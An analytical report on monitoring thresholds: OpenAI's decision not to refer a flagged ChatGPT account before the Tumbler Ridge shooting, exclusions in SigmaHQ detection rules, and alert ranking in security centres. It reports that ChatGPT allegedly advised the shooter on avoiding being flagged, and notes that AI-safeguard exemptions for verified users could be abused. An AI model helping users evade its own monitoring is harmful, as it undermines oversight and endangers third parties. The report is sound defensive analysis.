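Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for organisations whose legitimate cybersecurity work may trigger its safeguards. Verifying users can reduce refusals for defenders without lowering recall on everyone else's requests. But if membership relaxes the safeguards, it works like any other exclusion and also applies to a dishonest employee of a verified organisation or anyone who has stolen its credentials.

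## The flagged ChatGPT account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account that its automated monitor had flagged. Its staff had reviewed the account, and the company decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. The monitor had flagged the right account, but the staff applied a stricter test for telling the police, which OpenAI kept partly to spare users needless police visits.

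### From the flag to the ban

OpenAI explained its decision most fully in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and that staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy but did not refer the case because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

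| Stage | Question | Answer in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Does this account look as if it breaks the rules? | Yes |
| Human review | Did the user break the rules? | Yes |
| Ban | Should OpenAI close the account? | Yes |
| Referral | Is there an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others? | No |

The wording of the referral test comes from a statement OpenAI made ten days after the shooting, as reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

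How staff reached the decision is less clear. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. People suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says only that it considered a referral and found that the case did not qualify. These versions are compatible, since reviewers can recommend a report and someone else can decide against it.

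The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the shooting, said in a statement that OpenAI contacted it after the attack, according to a Canadian Press report on Castanet.

### Why the referral test missed the case

The ban depends on whether the user broke the usage policy, and the flag was correct about that. A referral depends on the much rarer case of a user who will seriously hurt someone. Most people who write violent things to a chatbot never attack anybody, so an alert can be right about a policy breach and still very likely be a false alarm about violence.

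The attack came more than seven months after the ban. The requirement that a risk be imminent will always exclude someone who writes about violence that far ahead without naming a place or a date, even if the intention is real. By the definitions used here, that makes the miss systematic. O'Leary more or less conceded this when she wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence.

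There are still good reasons to require an imminent threat. Police can do more with a named school and a date than with a disturbing story, and the requirement excludes many people who are angry, unwell or writing fiction. OpenAI told Global News that over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example if police arrive unannounced (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026). It has also cited privacy.

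Outside experts disagreed about how much weight these reasons deserve. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, Tracy Vaillancourt, a violence prevention researcher at the University of Ottawa, called the decision "a missed opportunity" but accepted that protecting users' privacy is difficult. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police.

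### How many people a lower threshold would report

O'Leary gave no figures for how many accounts OpenAI reviews, bans or refers, so all the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that in one year staff review 10,000 accounts that have broken the rules on violence. Ten belong to people who will attack someone, and the other 9,990 to people who never will. Under a strict test, staff refer four of the ten attackers' accounts and 1% of the others. Under a looser test that no longer requires a target or a date, they refer eight of the attackers' accounts and 10% of the others.

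| Hypothetical rule | Attackers referred (of 10) | Others referred (of 9,990) | Others referred per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 4 | about 100 | 25 |
| Looser test | 8 | about 1,000 | 125 |
| Refer every account | 10 | 9,990 | 999 |

The averages in the last column understate how many other people are referred for each attacker added by loosening the test. Moving from the strict test to the looser one adds four attackers and about 900 other people, or 225 for each additional attacker. Then referring everyone adds two more attackers and about 9,000 other people, or 4,500 for each additional attacker. If attackers were ten times rarer, with one among the 10,000 accounts, all these ratios would be about ten times higher.

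A referral also helps only if the police can act on it. If they stopped one in four of the attackers referred to them, the looser test would prevent one more attack for about every 900 additional people reported.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends mainly on what happens to the 900. If an officer makes a phone call or checks a database, most people would probably accept it to prevent a mass shooting. Sending armed officers to the homes of 900 people is harder to accept, because many of those people are in distress and some visits could end badly. Frequent reporting may also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. Fewer of the conversations the monitor is meant to detect would then take place, and some troubled users would lose a place where they might be directed to help.

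An extra review stage between the company and the police could improve the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, writes that talks between Solomon and OpenAI reportedly centred on having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. These experts could review many more cases than the police would want to follow up with a visit. They would still miss some threats, and strangers would still read users' private conversations. CIPPIC also points out that restricting access to chatbots, which lawmakers were considering, would not settle what a company must do once its systems detect alarming behaviour.

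### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and that under its revised criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems, although those systems had flagged the account it banned.

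O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the new criteria took effect and got no answer. If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, nobody had applied them to the account, which would have met them. Reviewers normally apply a new threshold to new alerts, and cases they closed under the old one stay closed unless someone decides to reopen them.

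After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, Solomon said that the company would reopen previously flagged cases. He expected OpenAI to review them under the new standard and report any that met it to the RCMP, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

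Banning Van Rootselaar's account did not stop her using ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it had a system for spotting banned users who return. Her later conversations were therefore separate from the record of the first account. A reviewer who knew that a user had already lost an account over violence would presumably take a new conversation about guns more seriously. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders but did not say whether the monitor had flagged anything on the second account.

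### What a report might have achieved

The warning signs are easier to connect after the shooting than they were in June 2025, when they were scattered. OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations. The Straits Times reported that the police knew of her mental health problems and at some point had removed guns from her home, which they later returned. She had also made a Roblox game in which players shot people in a shopping mall, but it had received only seven visits.

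OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same problem, because the company made it knowing what the user went on to do. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations, with names removed, into a batch from other banned accounts and ask reviewers who did not know the case to decide which to refer. If they picked out this account and few others, the original decision would look like a clear mistake. If they also referred hundreds of people who have since harmed nobody, it would look more like a miss to be expected under a defensible rule. The plaintiffs' allegation about the two employees matters because, if it is true, at least two people judged the threat credible before anyone knew the outcome.

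A lower threshold would have sent the case to the police, but it is uncertain how they would have responded. They had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack. They allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations from November 2025 until the day of the shooting. The police might therefore have found no plan if they had visited in June 2025.

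OpenAI's lawyers make a similar argument. According to Infobae, they say that she sent more than 10,000 messages without mentioning the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. The absence of the school's name is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search for the name would miss other relevant exchanges. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) cites reporting by Mother Jones that ChatGPT had discussed with her the use of a gun in a classroom and had advised her on how to avoid being flagged.

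The better argument for reporting is that the police could have combined the conversations with what they already knew. An account owner in the hypothetical batch has a one in 1,000 chance of being an attacker. Suppose that, among people who write such messages, attackers are 20 times as likely as the others to have had guns removed by police. A record of a past removal would then raise the owner's chance to about one in 50. That is far from proof, but it might justify a conversation with the family or a closer look before returning any guns.

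A relative told a Canadian newspaper that the police returned the guns about a month before the attack, and a report from OpenAI might have affected that decision. But whether keeping the guns would have helped is disputed. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school, while a court filing in November claims that it had returned a gun later used in the shooting. The evidence suggests that a report could have prevented the attack, but doesn't establish that it would have.

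### Lawsuits and inquiries in late 2026

Families of victims first sued OpenAI in April 2026. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed further suits in federal court in California. They allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The government of British Columbia sued on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

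By November there were 41 suits, and on the 18th OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. According to Infobae, OpenAI mainly argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff had invoked a duty to protect third parties that California law places on psychotherapists, and OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

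A ruling on that duty would affect where companies set their thresholds. A company that is liable for missed warnings but not for needless reports has a reason to report more people. If it is liable for neither, the pressure on its threshold comes mostly from users who object to being reported.

OpenAI also wants the case heard in British Columbia. According to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026), the province wants it to stay in California because the most important evidence, including the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear that dispute on 17 December.

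In June, British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened a separate inquiry into ChatGPT's use of personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour. In September, the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that the company had asked a court to review the order.

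On 3 December Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), she let the company withhold only practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and one name. She ordered the parties to file the complaints on 8 December with the remaining text restored, and to propose which parts of the full chat records should stay hidden.

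## Exclusions in public intrusion-detection rules

An exclusion in an intrusion-detection rule applies to every future event that matches it, whereas the decision by OpenAI's staff not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police applied to one account. Most organisations keep their rules private because the rules reveal what the organisation can and cannot detect. SigmaHQ is a public repository that practitioners from many organisations contribute to. Its version history shows when maintainers added each exclusion and whether anyone later removed it.

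### How a Sigma rule works

A detection rule is a query that software runs on each record in a stream of logs, such as records of programs starting or people logging in, to raise an alert on every match. Sigma is a text format for writing such a query once and converting it into the query languages of different log-search products. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, a study of the history of the SigmaHQ rule repository, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) counted 3,110 rules in the repository's main set in April 2026, of which 653 had at least one block of exclusions.

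The simplest rules have a block named "selection", which describes the suspicious activity, and the line "condition: selection". To make an exception, a maintainer describes the harmless case in a second block, usually named "filter", and changes the condition to "selection and not filter". The documentation for Wazuh, a security-monitoring product, presents this as the standard way to reduce false positives.

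One SigmaHQ rule alerts when someone deletes or disables certain scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Defender antivirus. Defender removes and re-adds its tasks during each upgrade, so each upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people.

The maintainer had few better options, because they could not ask every organisation to stop upgrading Defender, and deleting the rule would have removed all its coverage. For a team that receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, an exclusion is usually the sensible choice.

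A maintainer can also extend an existing exclusion. The example below simplifies a rule that alerts when a program reads the part of memory where Windows keeps login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer added the last entry in the list.

```
selection:
    action: read credential memory
filter:
    program:
        - Task Manager
        - antivirus scanner
        - antivirus updater
        - Windows system program    (added)
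condition: selection and not filter
```

The security company Sekoia's documentation explains that a logical "or" joins the entries in a Sigma list. The list is therefore a single test, however many entries it has. After the edit, the rule has the same blocks, number of tests and condition, but one more program can read the credentials without triggering an alert. Software that compares only the structure of the two versions will find no difference.

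### Edits that maintainers undid

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traces the histories of 6,859 rules from SigmaHQ and from a collection run by the software company Splunk. Maintainers had revised the detection logic of about 56% of the rules at least once. Long and Evans used the language model GPT-5 to compare successive versions and judge the purpose of each edit. It labelled 41.3% of the SigmaHQ edits as expanding coverage, 30.2% as reducing false positives, and the rest as doing both or having no clear direction.

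Edits to reduce false positives also came closer together, with a median of 32 days between two such edits to the same SigmaHQ rule, compared with 125 days between two expansions. This makes sense if users report false alarms soon after a rule goes into service, while new attack methods appear more slowly.

The study also looked for reversions, cases in which a rule's structure changed and the next edit restored the old one. It found 383 in SigmaHQ, with a median delay of 114.5 hours. The median covers only edits that maintainers undid, so it does not show how quickly they correct bad edits in general. It leaves out, for example, an exclusion added in 2021 and unchanged since.

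### Counting added and withdrawn exclusions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reused the SigmaHQ data to find out what happened to the other exclusions. They examined 8,234 edits, made over about nine years, that changed the detection logic of 2,355 rules. For each edit, their program compares three numbers before and after:

- *E*ₚ, the number of different tests in the rule's exclusions
- *E*ᵥ, the number of values in those tests
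- *S*ₚ, the number of tests in the rule's selections, leaving out any that match everything

Writing Δ for the change in a number, the program decides that an edit added an exclusion if

$$\bigl(\Delta E_p > 0 \ \text{ or } \ (\Delta E_p = 0 \text{ and } \Delta E_v > 0)\bigr) \ \text{ and } \ \Delta S_p \le 0$$

In the credential example, *E*ₚ stays at 1, *E*ᵥ rises from 3 to 4 and *S*ₚ does not change, so the edit counts. The condition on *S*ₚ is needed because maintainers sometimes add an exclusion only to make new coverage usable. In one edit, a maintainer made a rule watch an additional type of event and excluded the harmless events of that type. The rule detected more afterwards, so counting the edit as a loss would be wrong. An edit counts as a withdrawal if the exclusions shrink and the selections do not grow.

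By this test, 1,642 edits added exclusions and 304 withdrew them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. In 503 of the additions (31%), the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, which a purely structural comparison misses. Long and Evans recorded such edits as changed values, and their language model could judge the direction, so the gap is only in their structural categories.

Fewer than a quarter of the edited rules, 524 in all, gained an exclusion. But of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more and 37 with fewer. The average number of exclusions added per rule, after subtracting withdrawals, rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the repository does not explain the accumulation. The median rule was 492 days old when a maintainer added an exclusion, so the accumulation was not mostly fine-tuning of new rules either.

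Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's figures support the claim that detection rules accumulate exclusions, but not their stronger conclusion that "detection rules narrow over time". A rule's selections can widen while its exclusions accumulate, and according to the labels in the earlier study, maintainers widened SigmaHQ rules more often than they narrowed them.

### How reliable the counts are

The test misses some added exclusions. If a maintainer replaces two named programs with a whole folder, the counts fall and the test records a withdrawal, although the rule now ignores more. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran call their figures minimums because this error and two similar ones they describe all make the ratio look smaller.

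The test can also err in the other direction, because it counts individual values in exclusions but not in selections. Long and Evans describe a rule that detects system tools running under false names. Its maintainers repeatedly added a tool to the detection list and, in the same edit, added the tool's usual name to the exclusions. Under the published definition, such an edit adds an exclusion but no coverage, although the rule detects more than before.

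Dhananjeyan checked the test by labelling 120 edits by hand, without seeing the maintainers' explanatory messages. Of the edits the test had flagged, 58 were clear enough to judge, and 48 of those added an exclusion. The test's precision is therefore 0.828 (95% confidence interval 0.711 to 0.904).

Estimating recall required a sample of the edits that the test had not flagged. Among the 354 edits that the test classed as rewrites, 3 of the 9 judged were really added exclusions, which suggests about 118 misses in that group. A smaller group of 73 edits adds about 15 more, from 1 miss in 5. The two remaining groups showed none. At a precision of 0.828, about 1,360 of the 1,642 flagged edits are correct, so

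$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{1360}{1360 + 118 + 15} = 0.911$$

The samples behind this estimate are very small. The largest group has 5,861 edits, and its estimate of zero misses is based on 13 of them. Even if a fifth of the group were misses, a sample of 13 would contain none about 5% of the time. That many misses is unlikely because the exclusions did not change in these edits, but the sample alone cannot rule it out. Dhananjeyan also could not classify 27 of the 120 edits and discussed 15 with an AI assistant, and nobody else repeated any of the labelling.

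The labels recorded only whether an edit added an exclusion, so nobody checked how many of the 304 withdrawals were genuine. Correcting the 1,642 additions for the estimated precision and recall gives about 1,490. If all the withdrawals are genuine, the ratio of additions to withdrawals is then 4.9 to 1 instead of the published 5.4 to 1. This difference does not threaten the main result, but it means the true ratio could be lower than the published one.

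The maintainers' messages provide some independent support, since the test uses only the rules. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 30.9% of the messages the study matched to an added exclusion, compared with 3.0% of those for edits that neither added nor removed one.

### How long exclusions last

To measure how long exclusions last, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. An exclusion still in force in April 2026 has no known final lifetime, but it has lasted at least as long as anyone has observed it. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses this partial information:

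$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the estimated share of exclusions that last longer than time *t*. Each *tᵢ* is an age at which maintainers withdrew exclusions, *dᵢ* is the number they withdrew at that age, and *nᵢ* is the number that had lasted that long and were still under observation.

Suppose that maintainers add 100 exclusions and withdraw 10 within a year, so 90% survive the first year. Of the remaining 90, 40 are too recent to have a second year of data. Maintainers withdraw 2 of the other 50 during the second year, so 96% of those survive it. The estimated two-year survival is 0.90 × 0.96, or 86.4%. The 40 recent exclusions count only towards the first-year rate.

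In SigmaHQ, an estimated 93.3% of exclusions survived six months, 89.9% survived one year and 86.7% survived three years. The study left out 58 additions that it could not time or that lasted less than a day. Counting all 58 as immediate withdrawals would lower the three-year figure to about 84%.

The program treats an exclusion as withdrawn when the rule's exclusion counts return to their earlier level or below, without checking which exclusion the maintainer removed. If the maintainer removed a different one, the program can record the withdrawal too early, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran call 86.7% a lower bound.

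But the method can also miss a withdrawal. Suppose a rule has three exclusions, one edit adds a fourth, and a later edit adds two more. If a maintainer then removes the fourth, the count falls from six to five. The program records no withdrawal because the count has not returned to three or four, its levels before the two edits. The true three-year figure could therefore be somewhat lower than 86.7%, but it is unlikely to be much lower, since the test found only 304 edits that withdrew anything.

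An exclusion matters more if no other rule covers the same kind of attack. SigmaHQ's authors label their rules with techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The rules cover 329 techniques, and 84 of these have only one rule. If maintainers took account of the consequences, they might withdraw exclusions from those rules sooner. The study found no sign of this:

| Exclusions on | Number | Still in force |
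|---|---|---|
| The only rule for a technique | 71 | 63 (89%) |
| Rules whose techniques other rules also cover | 1,268 | 1,093 (86%) |

A statistical comparison of the two survival curves gave *p* = 0.49. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. This is weak evidence that the two groups are alike, because maintainers withdrew only eight exclusions in the smaller group. The data would also fit a true withdrawal rate in that group half as high as in the larger group, or one and a half times as high.

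### A placeholder that became permanent

The history of one rule shows how an exclusion can stay in place longer than its author intended. Windows can keep shadow copies, snapshots from which users can restore lost files. Backup programs work with these copies, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's files. The rule, *Suspicious Volume Shadow Copy VSS_PS.dll Load* (Neis, 2021), alerts when an unusual program loads one of the Windows components that manage shadow copies.

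For the first fifteen months, every exclusion in this rule named a specific program. On 31 October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the two "Program Files" folders, where Windows normally installs applications. According to a comment beside the exclusion, anyone who uses the rule should replace the folders with the exact applications known to load the component, such as backup software. This placeholder was still in the rule in April 2026.

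Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 27 exclusions over the life of this rule, of which 24 were still in force. Maintainers had slightly rewritten the other three, so they had never withdrawn an exclusion outright.

On the day the rule gained its folder exclusion, the contributor frack113 (2022) created *Suspicious Volume Shadow Copy Vssapi.dll Load*, a similar rule for a second Windows component. In February 2023, frack113 (2023) added a third, *Potentially Suspicious Volume Shadow Copy Vsstrace.dll Load*. Both now contain the first rule's folder exclusion and comment, so none of the three can catch what the exclusion makes the others miss. All three carry the same ATT&CK label, so counting rules per technique would make them look like backups for one another.

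The maintainers cannot carry out the instruction in the comment because they don't know which backup programs each organisation uses, so the placeholder's age does not prove that they were careless. Only the organisations can carry out the instruction, and the repository does not show whether they have.

ManageEngine, which sells security software, offers Neis's *Suspicious Volume Shadow Copy VSS_PS.dll Load* as a standard rule. The version on its website keeps the folder exclusion but leaves out the comment containing the request, so customers who read that version can't tell that the exclusion was only a placeholder.

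### Why nobody removes them

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they remove the alerts that would lead someone to review them. Staff usually reconsider a rule when it raises an alert. After someone adds an exclusion, the rule still alerts on other activity and appears to work, but it produces no evidence about the excluded activity. The same could happen wherever an operator exempts part of what a monitor covers, such as when a bank exempts certain transactions.

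The study did not test this hypothesis, but the timing of withdrawals fits it. Of the withdrawals, 52% came within six months and 76% within a year, with almost none after about two years. People who had recently added or approved an exclusion may have noticed a problem while they still remembered the reason for the exclusion.

However, the same pattern would appear if maintainers quickly corrected their mistakes and the remaining exclusions were right. A backup program that was harmless in 2021 is probably still harmless. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check how many of a sample of old exclusions are still justified.

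The shadow-copy rule also suggests that a lack of reminders cannot be the whole explanation. Whoever last modified it, in March 2024, left both the folder exclusion and its comment in place. A simpler reason may be that removing an exclusion takes more knowledge than adding one. A maintainer can add an exclusion after learning of one false alarm, but before removing it must find out why it exists, whether the reason still applies and who would start getting false alarms again.

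### What the repository cannot show

SigmaHQ is a shared rule repository, not a deployed security system. Its maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, and an exclusion that suits one of them reaches all the others that adopt the rule, including those that have never used the excluded software. But an organisation may delete exclusions it doesn't need, add its own or cover the gap with another product, and the repository doesn't record any of this. Since August 2024, Sigma has also supported separate filter files that apply an exclusion to many rules at once, and the study's data may not include these.

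Kaspersky's *Exclusions in a Sigma rule* states that users of one of its products cannot see the conditions of the rules supplied with it, because Kaspersky regards them as its intellectual property. Users can add exclusions to these rules but cannot inspect or remove the ones already there.

An exclusion also does little to weaken detection if an attacker cannot easily meet its conditions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 5,336 exclusion values that refer to a file's name or location. A program without special privileges could meet 64.1% of them, while 33.0% would first require write access to a protected part of the system. They also separated exclusions that name one file from those that cover a whole folder or a broad pattern.

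| | One file | Folder or broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No special privilege needed | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Privilege needed | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5% do not fit any of these four groups.

The 64.1% figure is probably too high, though nobody knows by how much, because the study classified each value separately even when an exclusion requires two conditions at once. For example, the shadow-copy rule exempts most of its listed program names only if the program is also in the protected Windows folder.

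The study observed no attacks either, so it does not show that anyone has used one of these gaps. It cites an experiment by Uetz and colleagues, who evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a company's network. The experiment shows that such rules have exploitable weaknesses, but not that attackers use exclusions to get past them.

### Expiry dates, warnings and an order of review

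The first remedy Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose is an expiry or review date for each exclusion. Some products already allow this. Elastic's security software lets users enter an expiry date when they add an exception to a rule, but the date is optional, and an exception without one lasts indefinitely. Microsoft also tells users of its monitoring product that changing a rule allows "more detailed and permanent exceptions" than automation does.

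When an exclusion expires, the alerts return and staff can see whether the harmless activity still occurs. If the hypothesis about missing alerts is right, the returning alerts restore the reminder that the exclusion removed. Expiry also brings back false alarms, and a busy team may renew every exclusion without checking whether it is still needed.

Yearly reviews would also be a lot of work. Over the nine years, SigmaHQ's maintainers averaged about three or four edits a week that added exclusions. Roughly 1,400 of those additions are still in force, and reviewing each one every year would mean about 27 reviews a week.

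A second proposal is to have software warn maintainers when they propose an exclusion for the only rule covering an attack technique. Such warnings would be rare enough to get attention, since only about one in twenty of the exclusions the study could classify was on such a rule. But the warning would depend on labels that rule authors assign and nobody checks. It would also miss the shadow-copy case, where the technique has several rules and at least three of them ignore the same folders.

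The third is to review exclusions in order of risk, starting with those that are broad and can be met without privilege. In SigmaHQ, the first round would cover 657 of the 5,336 values. Reviewers could leave alone another 984 that name a single file and require privilege. Software can determine both properties from the text of a rule, so it could also check new exclusions before a maintainer accepts them. At least one maintainer has already done something similar unprompted, replacing five loosely written exclusions with three more specific ones.

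Reviewers can use this order to decide which exclusions to check first, but it does not show which ones are wrong. A broad exclusion may be right for an organisation that runs the excluded software on every computer, and a narrow one may be a mistake. The folder exclusion in the shadow-copy rule would not be in the first round of checks, because an attacker needs elevated privileges to write to those folders.

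## Ranking and grouping alerts in security operations centres

An exclusion stops a rule from raising an alert. With ranking and grouping, the rule still raises the alert, but staff may never read it because it is too far down the queue or because someone has already judged its whole group harmless. An unread alert stays on record but does nothing to stop an attack.

### The alert stream at a supercomputing centre

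Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how many alerts a security operations centre receives and what causes them in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They studied 115.6 million alerts from April 2018 to July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. The alerts came from Zeek, a program that monitors network traffic. There were about 134,000 a day until August 2020, and just under 25,000 a day from December 2020, after the centre improved its rules and began blocking some suspicious addresses automatically. The automatic system handled 45% of those, leaving almost 14,000 a day for the staff.

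The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The interviews behind the "99% false positives" figure lacked this kind of count. Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers go through each category of alert and write rules for recognising legitimate activity, such as scans by security testers the centre had hired. The researchers counted only clear cases, so 49% is a minimum.

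The 0.01% figure is much less stable because only three successful attacks fall in this period, and they set off 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. Without the first attack, the share would be about one alert in a million instead of one in 13,000.

### What incident reports leave out

To find out which alerts belonged to successful attacks, Yang and colleagues used the reports that the centre's analysts write after investigating a break-in. Of the 227 reports since 2002, 11 fell in the years with alert data. The researchers took the attackers' network addresses and the compromised machines from each report and looked for alerts involving them on the same day.

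Seven of the 11 attacks had set off relevant alerts, although the alerts for two of them are missing from the logs and appear only in the report. The other four attacks were discovered through account owners or other people and tools. In three of these, the intruder had only taken a few files or credentials or sent a few phishing emails, which is barely visible in network traffic.

Seven out of 11 is not Zeek's recall, because an incident report exists only if somebody discovered the attack. The 11 therefore exclude any intrusion that set off no alert and that no user noticed. Other undiscovered attacks may have set off alerts that nobody read, and those alerts would now be among the 24% with an unknown cause. The data also omit alerts from security software on individual machines, which might have caught some of the four attacks that Zeek missed.

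### How alerts go unread

The attack with 1,101 alerts began at 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, when an intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password. Two minutes later the server began scanning other machines and set off its first alert. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11, almost three and a half hours later. The same intruder had scanned the centre's machines on five days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert that led to nothing.

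A queue sorted by time gives such an alert no priority over the other 17,000 or so that arrived that day. A ranking could have placed it higher, because the compromised server had 1,100 alerts in under four hours, while the average machine had 0.14 in a four-hour period.

Grouping can lose information even when staff read the alert. If one address scans 200 machines, Zeek raises a single alert that summarises the scan but doesn't list the machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 7.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts. They recovered more targets from records of network connections, which the centre deletes after two years. This raised the number of machines known to be targets from about 18,000 to about 69,000. The original alerts contained no sign that anyone had scanned the other roughly 51,000 machines.

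### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting is a ranking method that practitioners proposed in 2018 and Splunk users made popular. Each alert adds to a risk score for the machine or user it concerns, and staff receive a case only when the score passes a threshold or a certain pattern appears, such as three different rules firing on one machine within a day. A crashed document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but together they suggest that malware is stealing data. The method loses a true alert when the machine's score stays below the threshold.

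Organisations that adopted it have reported 80% fewer alerts, or an increase in the share of correct alerts from 7% to 33%. These figures describe workload and precision and don't show how many attacks fell below the threshold. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic evaluation. They replaced the threshold with a ranking, so that staff read from the top until they run out of time, and they tested five ways of scoring an alert:

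- Severity: the level that the rule's author assigned to it.
- Accumulation: how many alerts the same machine has around the same time.
- Variety: how many different rules fire on that machine around the same time.
- Rarity: how seldom that type of alert occurs in the period.
- Irregularity: whether that type of alert lacks a regular rhythm, since many harmless tasks run on a schedule.

The overall score is a weighted average of the five. To judge a ranking, the researchers used a measure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

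$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{false}})$$

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a random one and 0 for an inverted one. The researchers tested the combined score on eight datasets of 170 to about 23,000 alerts each. For each dataset, they used the average of the weights that worked best on the other seven, so the test data did not influence the weights. The combined score reached an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

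The combined score's advantage over severity is easier to see if staff can read only the top tenth of the queue. In the dataset with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. Ranking by the combined score put 43 of them in the top tenth, while ranking by severity put an average of 28.6 there. The severity figure is an average because many alerts share a severity level, so their order is partly random. In another dataset, which had 51 true alerts, the combined score put 50 in the top tenth and severity put 7.7 there.

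These results are strong, but they would probably be worse in a real centre. One minus the AUROC is the average share of false alerts that rank above a true one. With the supercomputing centre's 14,000 alerts a day, an AUROC of 0.92 would put about 1,100 false alerts ahead of the average true alert, and even an AUROC of 0.99 would put 140 ahead of it.

Only one of the eight datasets contains the ordinary activity of a real company, and all the attacks were simulated. Uetz and colleagues also left out a set of 130,000 alerts because only two came from the attack, too few for stable measures. The reason is sound, but of the sets they describe, this one was the closest to the base rate in the Illinois data.

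Accuracy also depends on waiting for later alerts. The best version scores each alert using those before and after it, so with a one-hour window the score arrives half an hour late. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, and in the dataset with 51 true alerts it fell from nearly 1 to 0.60, not much better than chance.

### Why rare attacks need not produce rare alerts

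Two of the datasets record the same simulated attack through different tools. Wazuh analyses logs from individual machines, and Suricata analyses network traffic. The table gives the AUROC of each score, using the period that worked best on average.

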